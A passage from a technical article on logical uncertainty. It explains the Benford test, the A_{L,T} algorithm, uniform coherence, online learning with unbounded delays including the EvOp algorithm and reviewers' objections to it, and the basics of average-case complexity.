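A later forum post, *Benford Test with Gaps*, mixes in sentences that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove, so that sentences look true with probability p, false with probability q and undecidable the rest of the time. A machine passes this version if its probabilities approach the interval from p to 1 − q. A more natural target might be p/(p + q), the share of true sentences among the decidable ones, but no machine M can always reach it. Suppose p and q are both 1/3, so that the target is 1/2, and change the nth sentence to "either the original sentence is true, or M gives a probability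 below 3/5 at least n times". If M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, then all but finitely many sentences keep their old status, M should approach 1/2, and it ends up below 3/5 infinitely often after all. If M does go below 3/5 infinitely often, every new sentence is true and M should approach 1. (The post has 2/3 here instead of 1, which leads to the same contradiction.)

### What nobody has proved

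A machine that passes the generalized test also passes the original one if the sentences about 3↑^n 3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2). That condition is a conjecture. Nobody has proved that 30.1% of these numbers begin with a 1, let alone that no fast program can identify which ones do. There is almost no numerical evidence either, since we know the first digits of only two of the numbers, and they are 2 and 7.

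In the 2016 conference version, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the frequency. They add that this doesn't matter much, because any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys Benford's law could replace the one in the test. Read literally, this is too broad, because the replacement must also be unpredictable. The numbers 3^n × 10^(3↑^n 3) grow even faster and obey the law, but each has the same first digit as 3^n, which is easy to find.

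The case for the conjecture rests on the behavior of other fast-growing sequences. Cai and colleagues considered numbers of the form a^(θ^n), with a greater than 1, and proved that for almost every θ above 1 the first digits of consecutive terms behave like independent draws from Benford's distribution. This doesn't settle the question for any particular θ, and even the first-digit frequencies for 2^(2^n) are an open problem. In an example from Berger and Hill, repeated squaring produces a sequence that obeys Benford's law from almost every starting number above 1, but starting from 10 it gives 100, 10,000 and so on, which all begin with a 1. For the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, …, in which each term is the square of the last plus 1, they report that there is "no theory at all" to decide whether it obeys the law.

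Some of these questions are at least as hard as questions about normal numbers. Multiplying log10(3) by 10^d moves its decimal point d places, so the first digit of 3^(10^d) depends on the digits of log10(3) after the dth decimal place. The numbers 3^(10^d) obey Benford's law if log10(3) is normal in base 10, but nobody has proved that it is. *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two* (2025) describes the same connection in base 3 between the numbers 2^(3^d) and the logarithm of 2, which also hasn't been proved normal.

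### The exception at powers of 10

The 2015 forum post used different numbers, A(n) = n↑^n n, known as Ackermann numbers. If n is 10 or a higher power of 10, A(n) is also a power of 10 and begins with a 1. The post therefore set the right answer to a probability of 1 for those values of n and log10(2) for all others.

In the comments, a reader doubted that the test was reasonable at every level of computing power, since A(n) is even whenever n is even. The author replied that the question concerned the first digit, not the last, and that anyone who doubted the assumption could substitute another sequence they believed was pseudorandom. The last digits are much easier to find. The last two digits of the powers of 3 repeat every 20 exponents, so 3↑^n 3 ends in 87 for every n ≥ 2, but nobody knows how to get the first digit from this. A follow-up post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Irreducible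 Patterns*, switched to 3↑^n 3, which is never a power of 10, so that every question would have the same reasonable answer.

The exception leaves the overall frequency unchanged, like the sevens placed at the powers of ten in a normal number, but it prevents the Ackermann sentences from forming a single irreducible pattern. A very short program can accept exactly the cases where n is a power of 10, and although these cases are rare, every sentence it accepts is true. Finitely many exceptions would not break the pattern, because a larger c would allow for them.

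The remedy is to split the sequence into the powers of 10, which form a pattern with probability 1, and the remaining sentences, which presumably form one with probability log10(2). A machine that passes the generalized test has to get both right. If someone found a similar exception among the numbers 3↑^n 3, a machine could pass the original test only by assigning wrong probabilities to those cases. The generalized test would still be correct, because its definition doesn't refer to 3↑^n 3 or 30.1%.

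## How can an algorithm learn that frequency without being told it?

To pass the generalized Benford test, a machine has to work out each pattern's probability from sentences it has already had time to settle. A natural method comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, developed in the 1960s. It considers every program that reproduces the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and takes the weighted average of their predictions of what comes next.

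*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) adapts this method to a limited running time. Without a time limit, the method would settle on a program that searches for proofs, which is always right but too slow to be useful for guessing. To forecast the answer to question N, the adapted predictor first computes as many true answers as it has time for, a number n much smaller than N. It then draws programs at random, favouring short ones, until it finds one that quickly gets all n answers right, and it runs that program on question N and prints the result. The programs may flip coins, so the forecast is the probability that the result is "true".

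There was good reason to expect this to work. Suppose a program does well in general but treats the Benford questions as even coin flips. A little extra code makes it answer "true" to those questions with probability 0.301, without changing its other answers. On average, each Benford question makes the altered program about 8% more likely than the original to match the true answers. After 1,000 questions, it is about 2^117 times as likely to match them, and this advantage keeps growing while the penalty for the extra code stays the same.

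### Why fitting past answers gives the wrong frequency

The problem is that a program is kept only if all its answers are right, so it can improve its chances by making a new answer agree with an old one, even if it had much less time to compute the old one.

Garrabrant's follow-up post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) works through an example. Let f be a sequence of bits whose nth member takes about 2^n steps to compute. To any faster algorithm, it looks like flips of a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. The questions ask for the bits of another sequence, E:

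E(2k) = f(2k)

E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k)

A program has k² steps to answer question k, which isn't enough to compute the answer, so the right forecast is 1/3 for an even-numbered question. For an odd-numbered one, it is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, because XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1.

When k = 10, question 21 asks for f(21) XOR f(10^10), and question 10^10 asks for f(10^10) alone. At question 21 a program has 441 steps, far fewer than the two million or so needed to compute f(21). At question 10^10 it has 10^20 steps, which is more than enough. If f(21) is 0, the two questions have the same answer, so a program that answers them differently must have got one wrong. The programs most likely to survive therefore copy their earlier answer. They answered 1 to question 21 with probability 4/9, so they also answer 1 to question 10^10 with probability 4/9. If f(21) is 1, they reverse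 their earlier answer and so answer 1 with probability 5/9.

The right forecast for question ten billion is still 1/3, because a guess made without knowing f(21) gives no evidence about f(10^10). But a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/3, independently of its earlier answer, has to guess correctly twice for each such pair of questions, while a copying program has to guess correctly only once. After ten pairs, the copying program is typically about 580 times as likely to have answered every question correctly. The copying program's forecasts at the powers of ten have an average squared error of 0.247, compared with 0.222 for a constant forecast of 1/3.

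This doesn't quite prove that the predictor fails on the full list of ZFC sentences. Garrabrant reports that it passes the weak Benford test, in which no other questions count, and "probably fails" the ordinary one. A commenter found a gap in the original counterexample. Garrabrant and the commenter then agreed on a version with only two kinds of sentence, but neither wrote a formal proof.

The failure depends on the delay between guessing an answer and learning it. According to *Bounded Solomonoff Induction Three Difficulty Settings*, the problem is almost completely solved if the predictor can compute every earlier answer before it faces the next question, because there are then no guesses with unknown answers for it to agree with. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Iterated Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction* proposes recomputing the whole chain of earlier guesses with the time available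 for the current question, but gives no proof that this works.

### Counting instead of rewarding programs

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls that his group spent about six months failing to pass the Benford test. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, which he calls "really hacky and ugly". The published version is A_{L,T}, where L is a program that searches ZFC for a proof or disproof of a sentence and T is the time limit from the definition of the test.

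A_{L,T} uses programs only to sort sentences into classes, and then counts how many of the earlier sentences in a class are true. The programs make no predictions, so they have no earlier guesses to preserve, and the fault in the Solomonoff-style predictor can't arise.

To assign a probability to sentence N, the algorithm considers every candidate P = j/N from 0 to 1, and every program shorter than log N bits that accepts N within T(N) steps. It uses each program both as X, to define a reference class that contains sentence N, and as Y, to pick out part of a reference class in case the frequency there is different.

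For each pair, the algorithm goes through the sentences from 1 to N and selects those that both X and Y accept. It runs L on each for T(N) steps, and stops counting at the first one that L fails to settle. Let Q be the number of sentences settled by then, F the fraction of them that are true, and K(X) and K(Y) the lengths of the programs in bits. The score is

B_N(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)) )

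The second quantity comes from the inequality that defines an irreducible pattern. It is the value that the constant c must exceed for the observed frequency F to be compatible with P. As the algorithm counts more sentences, this quantity stays bounded if P is the right probability for the class and otherwise grows almost as fast as √Q. The K(X) term penalises complicated reference classes, since a long enough program can define a class with any frequency.

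The algorithm outputs the P that minimises

max over Y of ( min over X of B_N(X, Y, P) )

For each Y, the algorithm finds the X that gives the lowest score, and it judges P by the worst of these lowest scores. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a search for a simple reference class that passes tests for pseudorandomness. They reason that a different class would then be unlikely to give a better forecast.

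### A worked example

Suppose N is a little over ten billion and only two programs accept it. One, called Broad, is 10 bits long and accepts ten billion sentences that L can settle, half of them true. The other, called Narrow, is 20 bits long and accepts 100 million of the same sentences, of which 30.1% are true. (Real programs would be much longer.) With natural logarithms, the scores for two candidate probabilities are:

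| Class X | Test Y | Sentences counted | Share true | Score if P = 0.5 | Score if P = 0.301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 10 billion | 50% | 10 | 1,124 |
| Narrow | Broad | 100 million | 30.1% | 117 | 20 |
| Broad | Narrow | 100 million | 30.1% | 58 | 10 |
| Narrow | Narrow | 100 million | 30.1% | 58 | 20 |

For example, the 58 comes from a gap of 0.199 multiplied by √Q = 10,000 and divided by 20 × 1.707.

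For P = 0.5, the lower of the two scores is 10 when Broad is the test. When Narrow is the test, both classes score 58, so the overall score is 58. For P = 0.301, the lower scores are 20 and 10, so the overall score is 20. The algorithm therefore prefers 0.301, which has the lower overall score, even though 0.5 is the frequency in the larger and simpler class.

However, it outputs 0.267 rather than 0.301. Every P between about 0.267 and 0.335 has the same overall score of 20, because the gap is too small to outweigh the length of Narrow. The published code tries the candidates in increasing order and changes its answer only for a strictly lower score, so it keeps the lowest of these. If Narrow accepted a trillion settled sentences with the same frequency, the output would be about 0.3006.

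### Why the output approaches the right probability

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be a program that recognises its members within the time limit. The proof that A_{L,T} gives the right answer on S uses Z in both roles.

Lemma 5.1 uses Z as the reference class. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, there is a constant c such that the frequency found using any test Y differs from p by no more than the allowance. The algorithm can only choose multiples of 1/N, but the one just below p is close enough that rounding adds little. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, with Z as the reference class, this multiple's score stays below C = K(Z) + c for every Y. This bound doesn't depend on N, so for every large enough N in S, at least one candidate has an overall score below C.

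Lemma 5.2 uses Z as the test to show that a wrong candidate eventually scores at least C. Suppose P differs from p by at least ε. Any class X whose program is at least C bits long scores at least C from its length alone, so only finitely many programs need checking. Some of these accept only finitely many members of S, and they can be ignored once N is large enough that they no longer accept it. Each of the others accepts infinitely many members of S. ZFC proves or disproves every one of these sentences, so the algorithm can count more and more of them as T(N) grows.

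The sentences that X and Z both accept are also a selection from S, so their frequency must approach p. That frequency therefore stays nearly ε away from P, and the score grows without limit. This holds for whichever X the algorithm picks, so taking the minimum over X can't keep the score of a wrong P bounded.

Theorem 5.3 combines the two lemmas. For large N in S, some candidate has an overall score below C, so the output, which has the lowest score, does too. Every candidate more than ε away from p has a score of at least C, so the output is within ε of p. Since ε can be as small as we like, the output converges to p.

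The proof gives no useful rate of convergence. If Z is 1,000 bits long and c is 1, the proof needs about 37 quadrillion settled sentences in the overlap with each short X to guarantee an error below 0.01. It also puts no limit on how long L takes to settle them.

### What the search costs

The algorithm tries N + 1 candidates, fewer than N programs as Y, fewer than N as X, and up to N earlier sentences for each combination, so it goes through its innermost loop about N^4 times. Each time, it simulates a few programs for at most T(N) steps. Simulating T steps of an arbitrary program takes a universal machine about T log T steps. The total is therefore at most a constant times

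T(N) × N^4 × log T(N),

which is exactly the limit R(N) in the Benford test. The predictor thus has more time than the programs that define and test the patterns, each of which gets only T(N).

In the worked example, N^4 is already 10^40. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't try to make the code efficient, and it repeats many simulations. Whether a program accepts a sentence doesn't depend on P or on the other program, so storing the results would reduce the simulations to about N².

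Even a running time of N² is impractical for sentences of ordinary length. If the list of sentences runs from shorter to longer, a sentence that takes 1,000 bits to write, or about 125 characters, has a number near 2^1000, and the published loop would run about 10^1204 times. A running time polynomial in N is exponential in the length of the sentence, so A_{L,T} does not run in time polynomial in the input size. The conference paper acknowledges that its running time is of no practical use, and presents the algorithm as evidence that the test can be passed.

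### Asking the same question with more time

A_{L,T} gives each sentence one probability and never revises it. It may therefore give a poor probability to a short, easy theorem that comes early in the list, and Theorem 5.3 doesn't rule this out. But we can get a second probability for the same theorem by putting two negation signs in front of it. The new sentence means the same thing but comes later in the list, so the algorithm has more time to run.

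By Corollary 6.2, if we keep adding double negations to a sentence, the probabilities of the resulting sentences tend to 1 if ZFC proves the original and to 0 if ZFC disproves it. This follows directly from Theorem 5.3, because the repeated double negations of a sentence that ZFC proves or disproves form an irreducible pattern with probability 1 or 0.

If the original sentence is independent of ZFC, L never settles any of its double negations, so the algorithm has nothing to count in a class made up of them. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions* says it is unclear whether the probabilities converge in this case.

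### Why one unsettled sentence stops the count

*Benford Test with Gaps* explains that stopping at the first sentence L can't settle in time, instead of skipping it, removes a kind of bias. Suppose half the sentences in a class are true, and that the true ones have short proofs while the false ones have only long disproofs. If an algorithm skipped unsettled sentences, nearly all the settled ones would be true, and it would forecast a probability close to 1.

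The count can still stop at a misleading moment, such as just before the first false sentence. The definition of an irreducible pattern already allows for this, because its inequality holds at every sample size.

The drawback is that the algorithm can't count any later sentence in a class until it has decided a hard one, and an undecidable sentence blocks the rest forever. If the continuum hypothesis is third in a class, the algorithm can never count more than two sentences from that class. A slightly longer program could define the same class without the undecidable sentences, but only if they are few or easy to recognise. Theorem 5.3 avoids the problem by applying only to patterns in which ZFC settles every sentence.

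### Related sentences

A_{L,T} never compares its probability for one sentence with its probability for another. For each n, exactly one of the nine sentences "3↑^n 3 begins with a 1" through "3↑^n 3 begins with a 9" is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. If each digit's sentences form an irreducible pattern with that digit's Benford probability, the algorithm's nine probabilities do add up to 1 in the limit, but only because each separately approaches the right value. At any particular n they can add up to something else, and outside irreducible patterns the algorithm may never correct the total.

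An assignment of probabilities to all sentences is coherent if theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability of A always equals the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". No algorithm can compute a coherent assignment. *Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) therefore applies a similar rule to a reasoner that revises its probabilities in stages. The main condition applies to three sequences of sentences that a program can list in polynomial time. If the theory proves, for every n, that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, then the probabilities the reasoner gives them at stage n must have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows.

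This forces the reasoner's probabilities for equivalent sentences to approach each other. Suppose the theory proves that A_n and B_n are equivalent for every n, even if the proofs become extremely long. Exactly one of A_n, "not A_n" and a fixed contradiction is true, and the same holds if B_n replaces the first A_n but "not A_n" stays. Each set of probabilities must add up to 1 in the limit, so subtracting one sum from the other shows that the probabilities of A_n and B_n differ by an amount that tends to zero. They may become close long before the reasoner could find the proofs, although a single stage of its calculation may take exponential time or longer.

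Uniform coherence has the opposite weakness to A_{L,T}. It makes the probabilities of the ten possible values of a distant digit of pi add up to 1 in the limit, but like Hacking's rule, it doesn't require each of them to be 1/10. *Uniform Coherence* says it was not yet clear how to combine the two approaches. Stopping the count at unsettled sentences also seemed to interfere with coherence. The two goals don't directly conflict, because the Benford test concerns only sentences that ZFC settles, while the additional requirements of a coherent limit concern only those it doesn't. But no algorithm can tell in general whether ZFC settles a given sentence.

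Garrabrant found a way to combine them in February 2016. He noticed that a reasoner who fails the Benford test or fails to reach a coherent limit can be exploited by gamblers, though a different kind in each case. A gambler who starts with finite wealth and sees the probabilities each day could make unlimited gains by betting against either failure. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* recounts that he and a colleague, Jessica, showed the same day how to set probabilities that no gambler of a suitable kind can exploit in this way, and that such probabilities pass the Benford test and have a coherent limit. This became the basis of the logical induction algorithm.

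## What happens when the answers needed for learning arrive later and later?

A predictor that learns from past answers, as A_{L,T} does, can use an answer only after it has been computed, and harder questions take longer to answer. Suppose question n takes 2^n steps to answer, and the predictor has had n³ steps by the time it must guess. At question 1,000, the latest answer it could have computed is the 29th. At question 1,000,000, it is the 59th. The number of known answers keeps growing, but their share of the questions so far has fallen from about 3% to 0.006%.

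These few answers can also be unrepresentative. If the questions are whether various computer programs ever stop, running the programs can only produce the answer "yes", because running a program never shows that it will run forever. A forecaster that relied on the frequency among the answers it had seen would predict "yes" every time.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, treat this as a problem in online learning, where a learner makes a series of predictions and sees outcomes along the way. For example, a learner that has watched many small runs of a physics simulator might try to predict a run too large to carry out. No learner can predict every computation well, but it should find the predictable ones. Suppose the questions alternate between whether the nth program stops and whether the 10^n-th decimal of pi is a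 7. When a good learner can't compute the digit, it should assign a probability of about 10% to a 7, however badly it predicts the programs.

It is hard to say what makes 10% the correct probability for a fixed digit. The paper avoids this question by letting the outcomes be random, so there is a true probability for each forecast to match.

### How a lucky gambler beats the best forecaster

Researchers in online learning usually measure a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster in a given pool, chosen with hindsight. If the average regret per prediction tends to zero, the learner eventually does about as well as that forecaster, but long delays before the answers arrive can make this impossible.

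In the paper's example, someone flips a fair coin and asks the learner to predict the result once, flips a second coin and asks ten times, flips a third and asks a hundred times, and so on. The learner gets the answers about a coin only after making all its predictions about it. The best forecast is always 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4 on each prediction.

After seven coins, the learner has made 1,111,111 predictions, a million of them about the seventh coin. A forecaster who always says 1/2 has a total loss of about 277,778. A gambler who is always certain of heads has a total loss of at most 111,111 if the seventh coin lands heads, even if all six earlier coins landed tails.

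Suppose the pool also contains a gambler who is always certain of tails. Whichever way the latest coin lands, one of the two gamblers was right about it and has an average loss of at most 0.1 per prediction. But any learner's expected loss is at least 0.25 per prediction, because it has no information about the coin. Its expected average regret at the end of each batch is therefore at least 0.15, so it does not tend to zero.

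Giving later predictions less weight doesn't solve the problem. Weighting the nth prediction in proportion to 1/n makes the batches count about equally, but the gamblers regain their advantage if the kth batch has 10^(10^k) predictions. Choosing the weights to suit each case would amount to hard-coding the right forecaster. Garrabrant and colleagues expect the same problem with deterministic computations, for example if increasingly large simulations contain more and more copies of one chaotic subsystem.

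### Waiting for one answer before counting the next

The gamblers benefit from making many identical predictions before any of the answers arrive. The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on predictions far enough apart. For each pair of forecasters, it counts the first prediction on which they differ by more than 1/m, then waits for the answer before looking for another disagreement.

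In the coin example, EvOp counts at most one prediction per coin. After 100 coins, the heads gambler has a counted loss of about 50, and the forecaster who says 1/2 has a counted loss of 25. The chance that the gambler's loss is no higher than the forecaster's is less than one in a million.

For squared error, the score of forecaster i against forecaster j is the sum, over the counted predictions, of

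(loss of i) − (loss of j) − ε/m²,

where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. EvOp adds i − j − m to this and takes the maximum over all j and m. It then copies the forecaster whose maximum is lowest. The added term favours forecasters near the start of the list, and means that rivals further down need more evidence to count against them.

The guarantee concerns Bayes-optimal forecasters, which always minimise their expected loss given the answers so far and make predictions only on questions whose answers will eventually arrive with probability 1. If the pool contains a forecaster that is Bayes-optimal on some sequence of questions, EvOp's losses on that sequence approach that forecaster's losses.

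The proof uses the fact that, under squared error, a forecast that differs from the true probability by d has an expected loss d² higher than the best forecast. A forecaster that keeps differing from the optimal one by more than 1/m therefore loses at least 1/m² more per counted prediction, on average. The allowance of ε/m² is too small to offset this, so that forecaster's score grows without limit, while the optimal forecaster's score stays bounded. Only finitely many forecasters can ever have a score below that bound, and those that remain in contention on these questions must approach the optimal forecasts.

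This is why the theorem requires a strongly convex loss function, meaning one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Absolute error isn't strongly convex. For a fair coin, every forecast from 0 to 1 has an expected absolute error of 1/2, so no amount of evidence could distinguish the gamblers from the forecaster who says 1/2.

EvOp can be extremely slow. In the coin example, the number of predictions it needs to collect its 100 results is 100 digits long. If the answer to question n arrives only at time 2^n, the predictions it counts can be as widely spaced as those for questions 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a question whose number has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues write that to call their bounds weak "is an understatement". The theorem also gives no guarantee if the pool contains good forecasters but no optimal one.

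The result also doesn't apply directly to mathematics, where the outcomes aren't random. The proof should carry over to any fixed sequence that looks random to all the forecasters in the pool, but the paper leaves open how to define "looks random" for forecasters with limited time. Irreducible patterns are one attempt at a definition, for sequences with a constant probability.

### What the reviewers objected to

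In 2016, while deciding whether to fund MIRI, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked outside experts and its own advisers to assess some of MIRI's papers. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of the paper on delays, two of them external.

One external reviewer found two gaps in the proof that the optimal forecaster's score stays bounded (Lemma 7 in the version under review and Lemma 1 in a later one). First, the proof treated each counted prediction as a fair bet given the information available at the time, but the paper's definition of that information included whether the series of counted predictions would ever end. That can depend on future answers, so knowing it might change the odds on the current prediction. Second, the proof used a random quantity in an inequality that holds only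 for fixed numbers.

The reviewer suspected the proof could be repaired, though not easily, and suggested using martingales, the standard mathematical model of a gambler's fortune in a fair game. This looks workable because, when an answer arrives, EvOp has already determined whether to count the prediction.

The revised version of 7 September 2016 applies the inequality to fixed values, as the reviewer had proposed, and lists a paper on delays that the reviewer had found missing. But its definition of the available information still depends on whether the series of counted predictions ends, which was the reviewer's first objection. It also still describes a 2013 framework by Joulani, György and Szepesvári as limited to bounded delays, which the reviewer had said was incorrect.

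The other external reviewer doubted the coin example, believing that the forecaster who says 1/2 has vanishing regret in expectation. That depends on when we pick the rival. If we pick the forecaster with the lowest expected loss, the one who says 1/2 wins, with a loss of 1/4 per prediction against 1/2 for each gambler. If we pick the best forecaster after each run and then average over runs, as the paper does, the luckier gambler is always ahead. The example shows that regret measured with hindsight is a poor guide here, but it doesn't rule out measuring regret the first way.

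The first reviewer also asked why the paper leaves out the simplest method, which gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past losses. The coin example suggests why this method would fail. Suppose the losses are divided by the square root of the number of predictions, a common choice. If the seventh coin lands heads, the heads gambler has at least e^158 times the weight of the forecaster who says 1/2. The method would start its next ten million predictions by giving heads a probability near 1, with an even chance of being wrong about all of them.

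The objections to the paper's significance are harder to answer. The first reviewer called the assumption of an optimal forecaster very strong and the conclusion, which holds only in the limit, very weak. The same reviewer thought it close to self-defeating to use unbounded computing power on a problem that exists only because computing power is scarce. The second thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. (The first had estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, and longer for a correct write-up.)

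Open Philanthropy's reviewer argued that assuming an optimal forecaster comes close to assuming that anything that predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well. Why this would hold is a large part of what a theory of logical uncertainty needs to explain. EvOp shows how to recognise such a forecaster despite the delays, but not why one should exist or how to build it.

Soares (2016), written by MIRI's director at the time, concedes much of this. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* says that neither this paper nor the one on uniform coherence is particularly compelling on its own. But Soares found it interesting that the simplest ways of learning frequencies and of respecting logical relations seemed incompatible, and that trying to combine them led to logical induction. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong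 reservations" about its research.

### How much delay a learner can tolerate

Delays can grow without limit and still do little harm if they grow slowly enough. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi, 2015) proves that standard algorithms have a regret of at most about √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If the nth answer arrives √n rounds late, D grows like T^1.5 over T rounds, so the average regret is at most about T^(−1/4), which tends to zero.

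In the coin example, the answers to the million predictions about the seventh coin arrive after an average delay of half a million rounds. D is about 5 × 10^11, and its square root is about 710,000, a large fraction of the 1,111,111 predictions. The bound on average regret therefore does not approach zero, which agrees with the impossibility result.

A learner doesn't need to know the delays in advance. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) gives a single learner a way to adjust its learning rate as it goes, even when delays are unbounded. This works because the learner can tell which answers are still outstanding, whereas learners spread over a network generally can't. But when questions take exponentially longer to settle, nearly all the answers are outstanding at any time, and these results guarantee very little.

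### Answers that never arrive

EvOp's guarantee allows any finite delay, but it doesn't cover questions that are never answered. In logic, these are the undecidable sentences, and a forecaster often can't distinguish them from sentences with very long proofs. The Benford test with gaps, described earlier, includes them. If p is the share of provable sentences and q the share of disprovable ones, the test requires only that a machine's probabilities approach the interval from p to 1 − q. The right forecast would be p if all the undecidable sentences were false, and 1 − q if they were all true.

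A machine can also meet the interval requirement in the self-referring example that rules out the stricter target p/(p + q). In that example, p and q are both 1/3, and the sentences change only if the machine assigns a probability below 3/5. If it always assigns 0.65, the sentences keep their original status, and 0.65 lies within the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. In *Benford Test with Gaps*, Garrabrant says he does not yet know of an algorithm that passes even this weaker test.

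Two questions at the end of the Benford paper also concern undecidable sentences. A_{L,T} converges on each sentence that ZFC proves or disproves as we keep adding double negations to it. In Question 6.3, Garrabrant and colleagues ask whether a machine that passes the generalized Benford test can do this for every sentence. In Question 6.5, they ask whether the limits can also be coherent.

*Uniform Coherence*, later renamed *Inductive Coherence*, provides coherent limits but not the right frequencies, and according to one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, its algorithm takes double-exponential time. Soares replied that this was progress because the existing ideal methods were uncomputable. *Logical Induction* provides both properties. Its theorem on pseudorandom frequencies applies to sequences of decidable sentences that a program can list quickly. If no betting rule of a certain kind can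 distinguish a sequence from flips of a biased coin, the probabilities approach the coin's bias. This answers both questions in substance, though not word for word, because the paper uses its own definition of a random-looking sequence and its own time limits. Its gamblers have finite wealth, which limits how much they can stake on one coin before the answer arrives, however often the question is repeated.

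No algorithm can calculate how long convergence will take. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence, a stage after which its probability stays within 1/4 of a coherent limit. We could then run the machine to that stage and check whether the probability is above 1/2. This check would always finish, and it would pass every theorem and fail every disprovable sentence. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for a consistent theory as strong as ordinary arithmetic. The reviewer who criticised the running time of *Inductive Coherence* had suspected this, and pointed out that in practice someone who has to act on an early probability has no general way to tell how far it is from the final one.

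## What makes a problem hard on typical inputs?

Kosoy's estimators answer questions drawn at random, so the relevant difficulty is that of a typical question. Complexity theory has mostly studied the hardest question of each size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Such a problem can still be easy on nearly all inputs.

An NP-complete problem can be easy on typical inputs. Three-colouring, for example, asks whether each point in a network can be given one of three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Suppose we flip a coin for each pair of points to decide whether to link them. Any four points form six pairs, so all four are linked to one another with probability 1/64. Four such points need four colours, which makes three-colouring the network impossible. If we split 4,000 points into 1,000 separate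 groups of four, the chance that no group is fully linked is (63/64)^1000, or about one in seven million. An algorithm that checks these groups can therefore correctly answer "no" almost every time. Levin and Venkatesan, in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, note that the hard instances of an NP-complete problem "may be extremely rare".

### Questions that come with a distribution

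A distributional problem is a yes-or-no question about strings, together with a probability distribution over the strings for each size n. Three-colouring for coin-flip networks is one distributional problem, and three-colouring for networks that come from school timetables is another, which may be much harder.

If we allow every distribution, typical questions can be as hard as the worst ones. Suppose each string x has a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. If an algorithm gets any string of length n wrong, the first such string has a short description, namely "the first string of length n that this algorithm gets wrong". Writing down n takes a little more than log n bits, so this string has a probability of at least a constant times 1/(n log² n). An algorithm whose error rate is below 1/n³ therefore makes no mistakes once n is large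 enough. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) gives this proof, which is due to Li and Vitányi and works for any decidable problem.

Most of the theory therefore uses samplable distributions, which a fast algorithm can draw from by flipping coins. A narrower class also requires a fast way to calculate the total probability of all strings up to a given one. For example, we can easily sample the product of two random primes of a given length, but calculating these totals would reveal whether a number is such a product, and nobody knows a fast way to tell.

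### Why average running time is the wrong measure

The theory began with Leonid Levin's *Average Case Complete Problems*, a two-page paper from 1986. Levin needed a definition of "fast on average", and the obvious choice, a polynomial expected running time, does not work. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, considers an algorithm that takes n steps on most inputs but 2^n steps on a fraction 2^(−n) of them. Its average is

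n × (1 − 2^(−n)) + 2^n × 2^(−n) ≈ n + 1.

Moving an algorithm to a different kind of machine can square its running time, as when a Turing machine with one tape imitates one with two. The average then becomes

n² × (1 − 2^(−n)) + 2^(2n) × 2^(−n) ≈ n² + 2^n.

For n = 100, the change of machine raises the average running time from 101 steps to about 10^30. Polynomial time is supposed to be insensitive to such changes. The median running time is insensitive to them, but an algorithm can have a small median and still take exponential time on 30% of inputs.

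Levin's solution is to shrink the running time before averaging it. Let t(x) be the number of steps on input x and |x| the length of x. An algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if, for some ε above 0, the expected value of

t(x)^ε / |x|

stays bounded as the inputs grow. In the example, ε = 1 works for the original algorithm and ε = 1/2 for the slower version, because taking the square root undoes the squaring.

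An equivalent condition is that the chance of needing more than T steps is at most a polynomial in n divided by T^ε, so long runs are acceptable if they are rare enough. Impagliazzo describes this as a contest between someone who poses problems and someone who solves them. A poser who samples at random needs time at least a small power of T to find an instance that takes the solver more than T steps, so the poser never has more than a polynomial advantage.

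### Admitting failure and making mistakes

Waiting for an exponentially long run to finish is impractical, so an errorless algorithm stops early and outputs "don't know" on at most a chosen fraction δ of inputs. Every other answer it gives is correct. Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that a problem has a fast algorithm in Levin's sense exactly when it has an errorless one whose running time is polynomial in n/δ. We can turn Levin's version into an errorless algorithm by setting a time limit. We can convert an errorless algorithm back by running it with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it answers.

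A heuristic algorithm always outputs an answer, but it may be wrong on a fraction δ of inputs and does not flag its errors. In 1995 Impagliazzo did not know whether NP could be easy on average in this weaker sense but not in Levin's.

A forecaster benefits from being warned when an algorithm fails. If δ is 1%, a forecaster using an errorless algorithm can say 1/2 whenever the algorithm gives up, for an average squared error of at most 0.0025. A forecaster who completely trusts a heuristic algorithm can have an average squared error of 0.01. Conversely, rounding forecasts to 0 or 1 gives wrong answers at a rate of at most four times their average squared error, because each wrong answer comes from a forecast that was off by at least 1/2. Kosoy points out that a problem therefore has forecasts with negligible squared error exactly when it has a heuristic algorithm with a negligible error rate.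 Optimal estimators matter for problems that have no such algorithm.

### Reductions that keep common questions common

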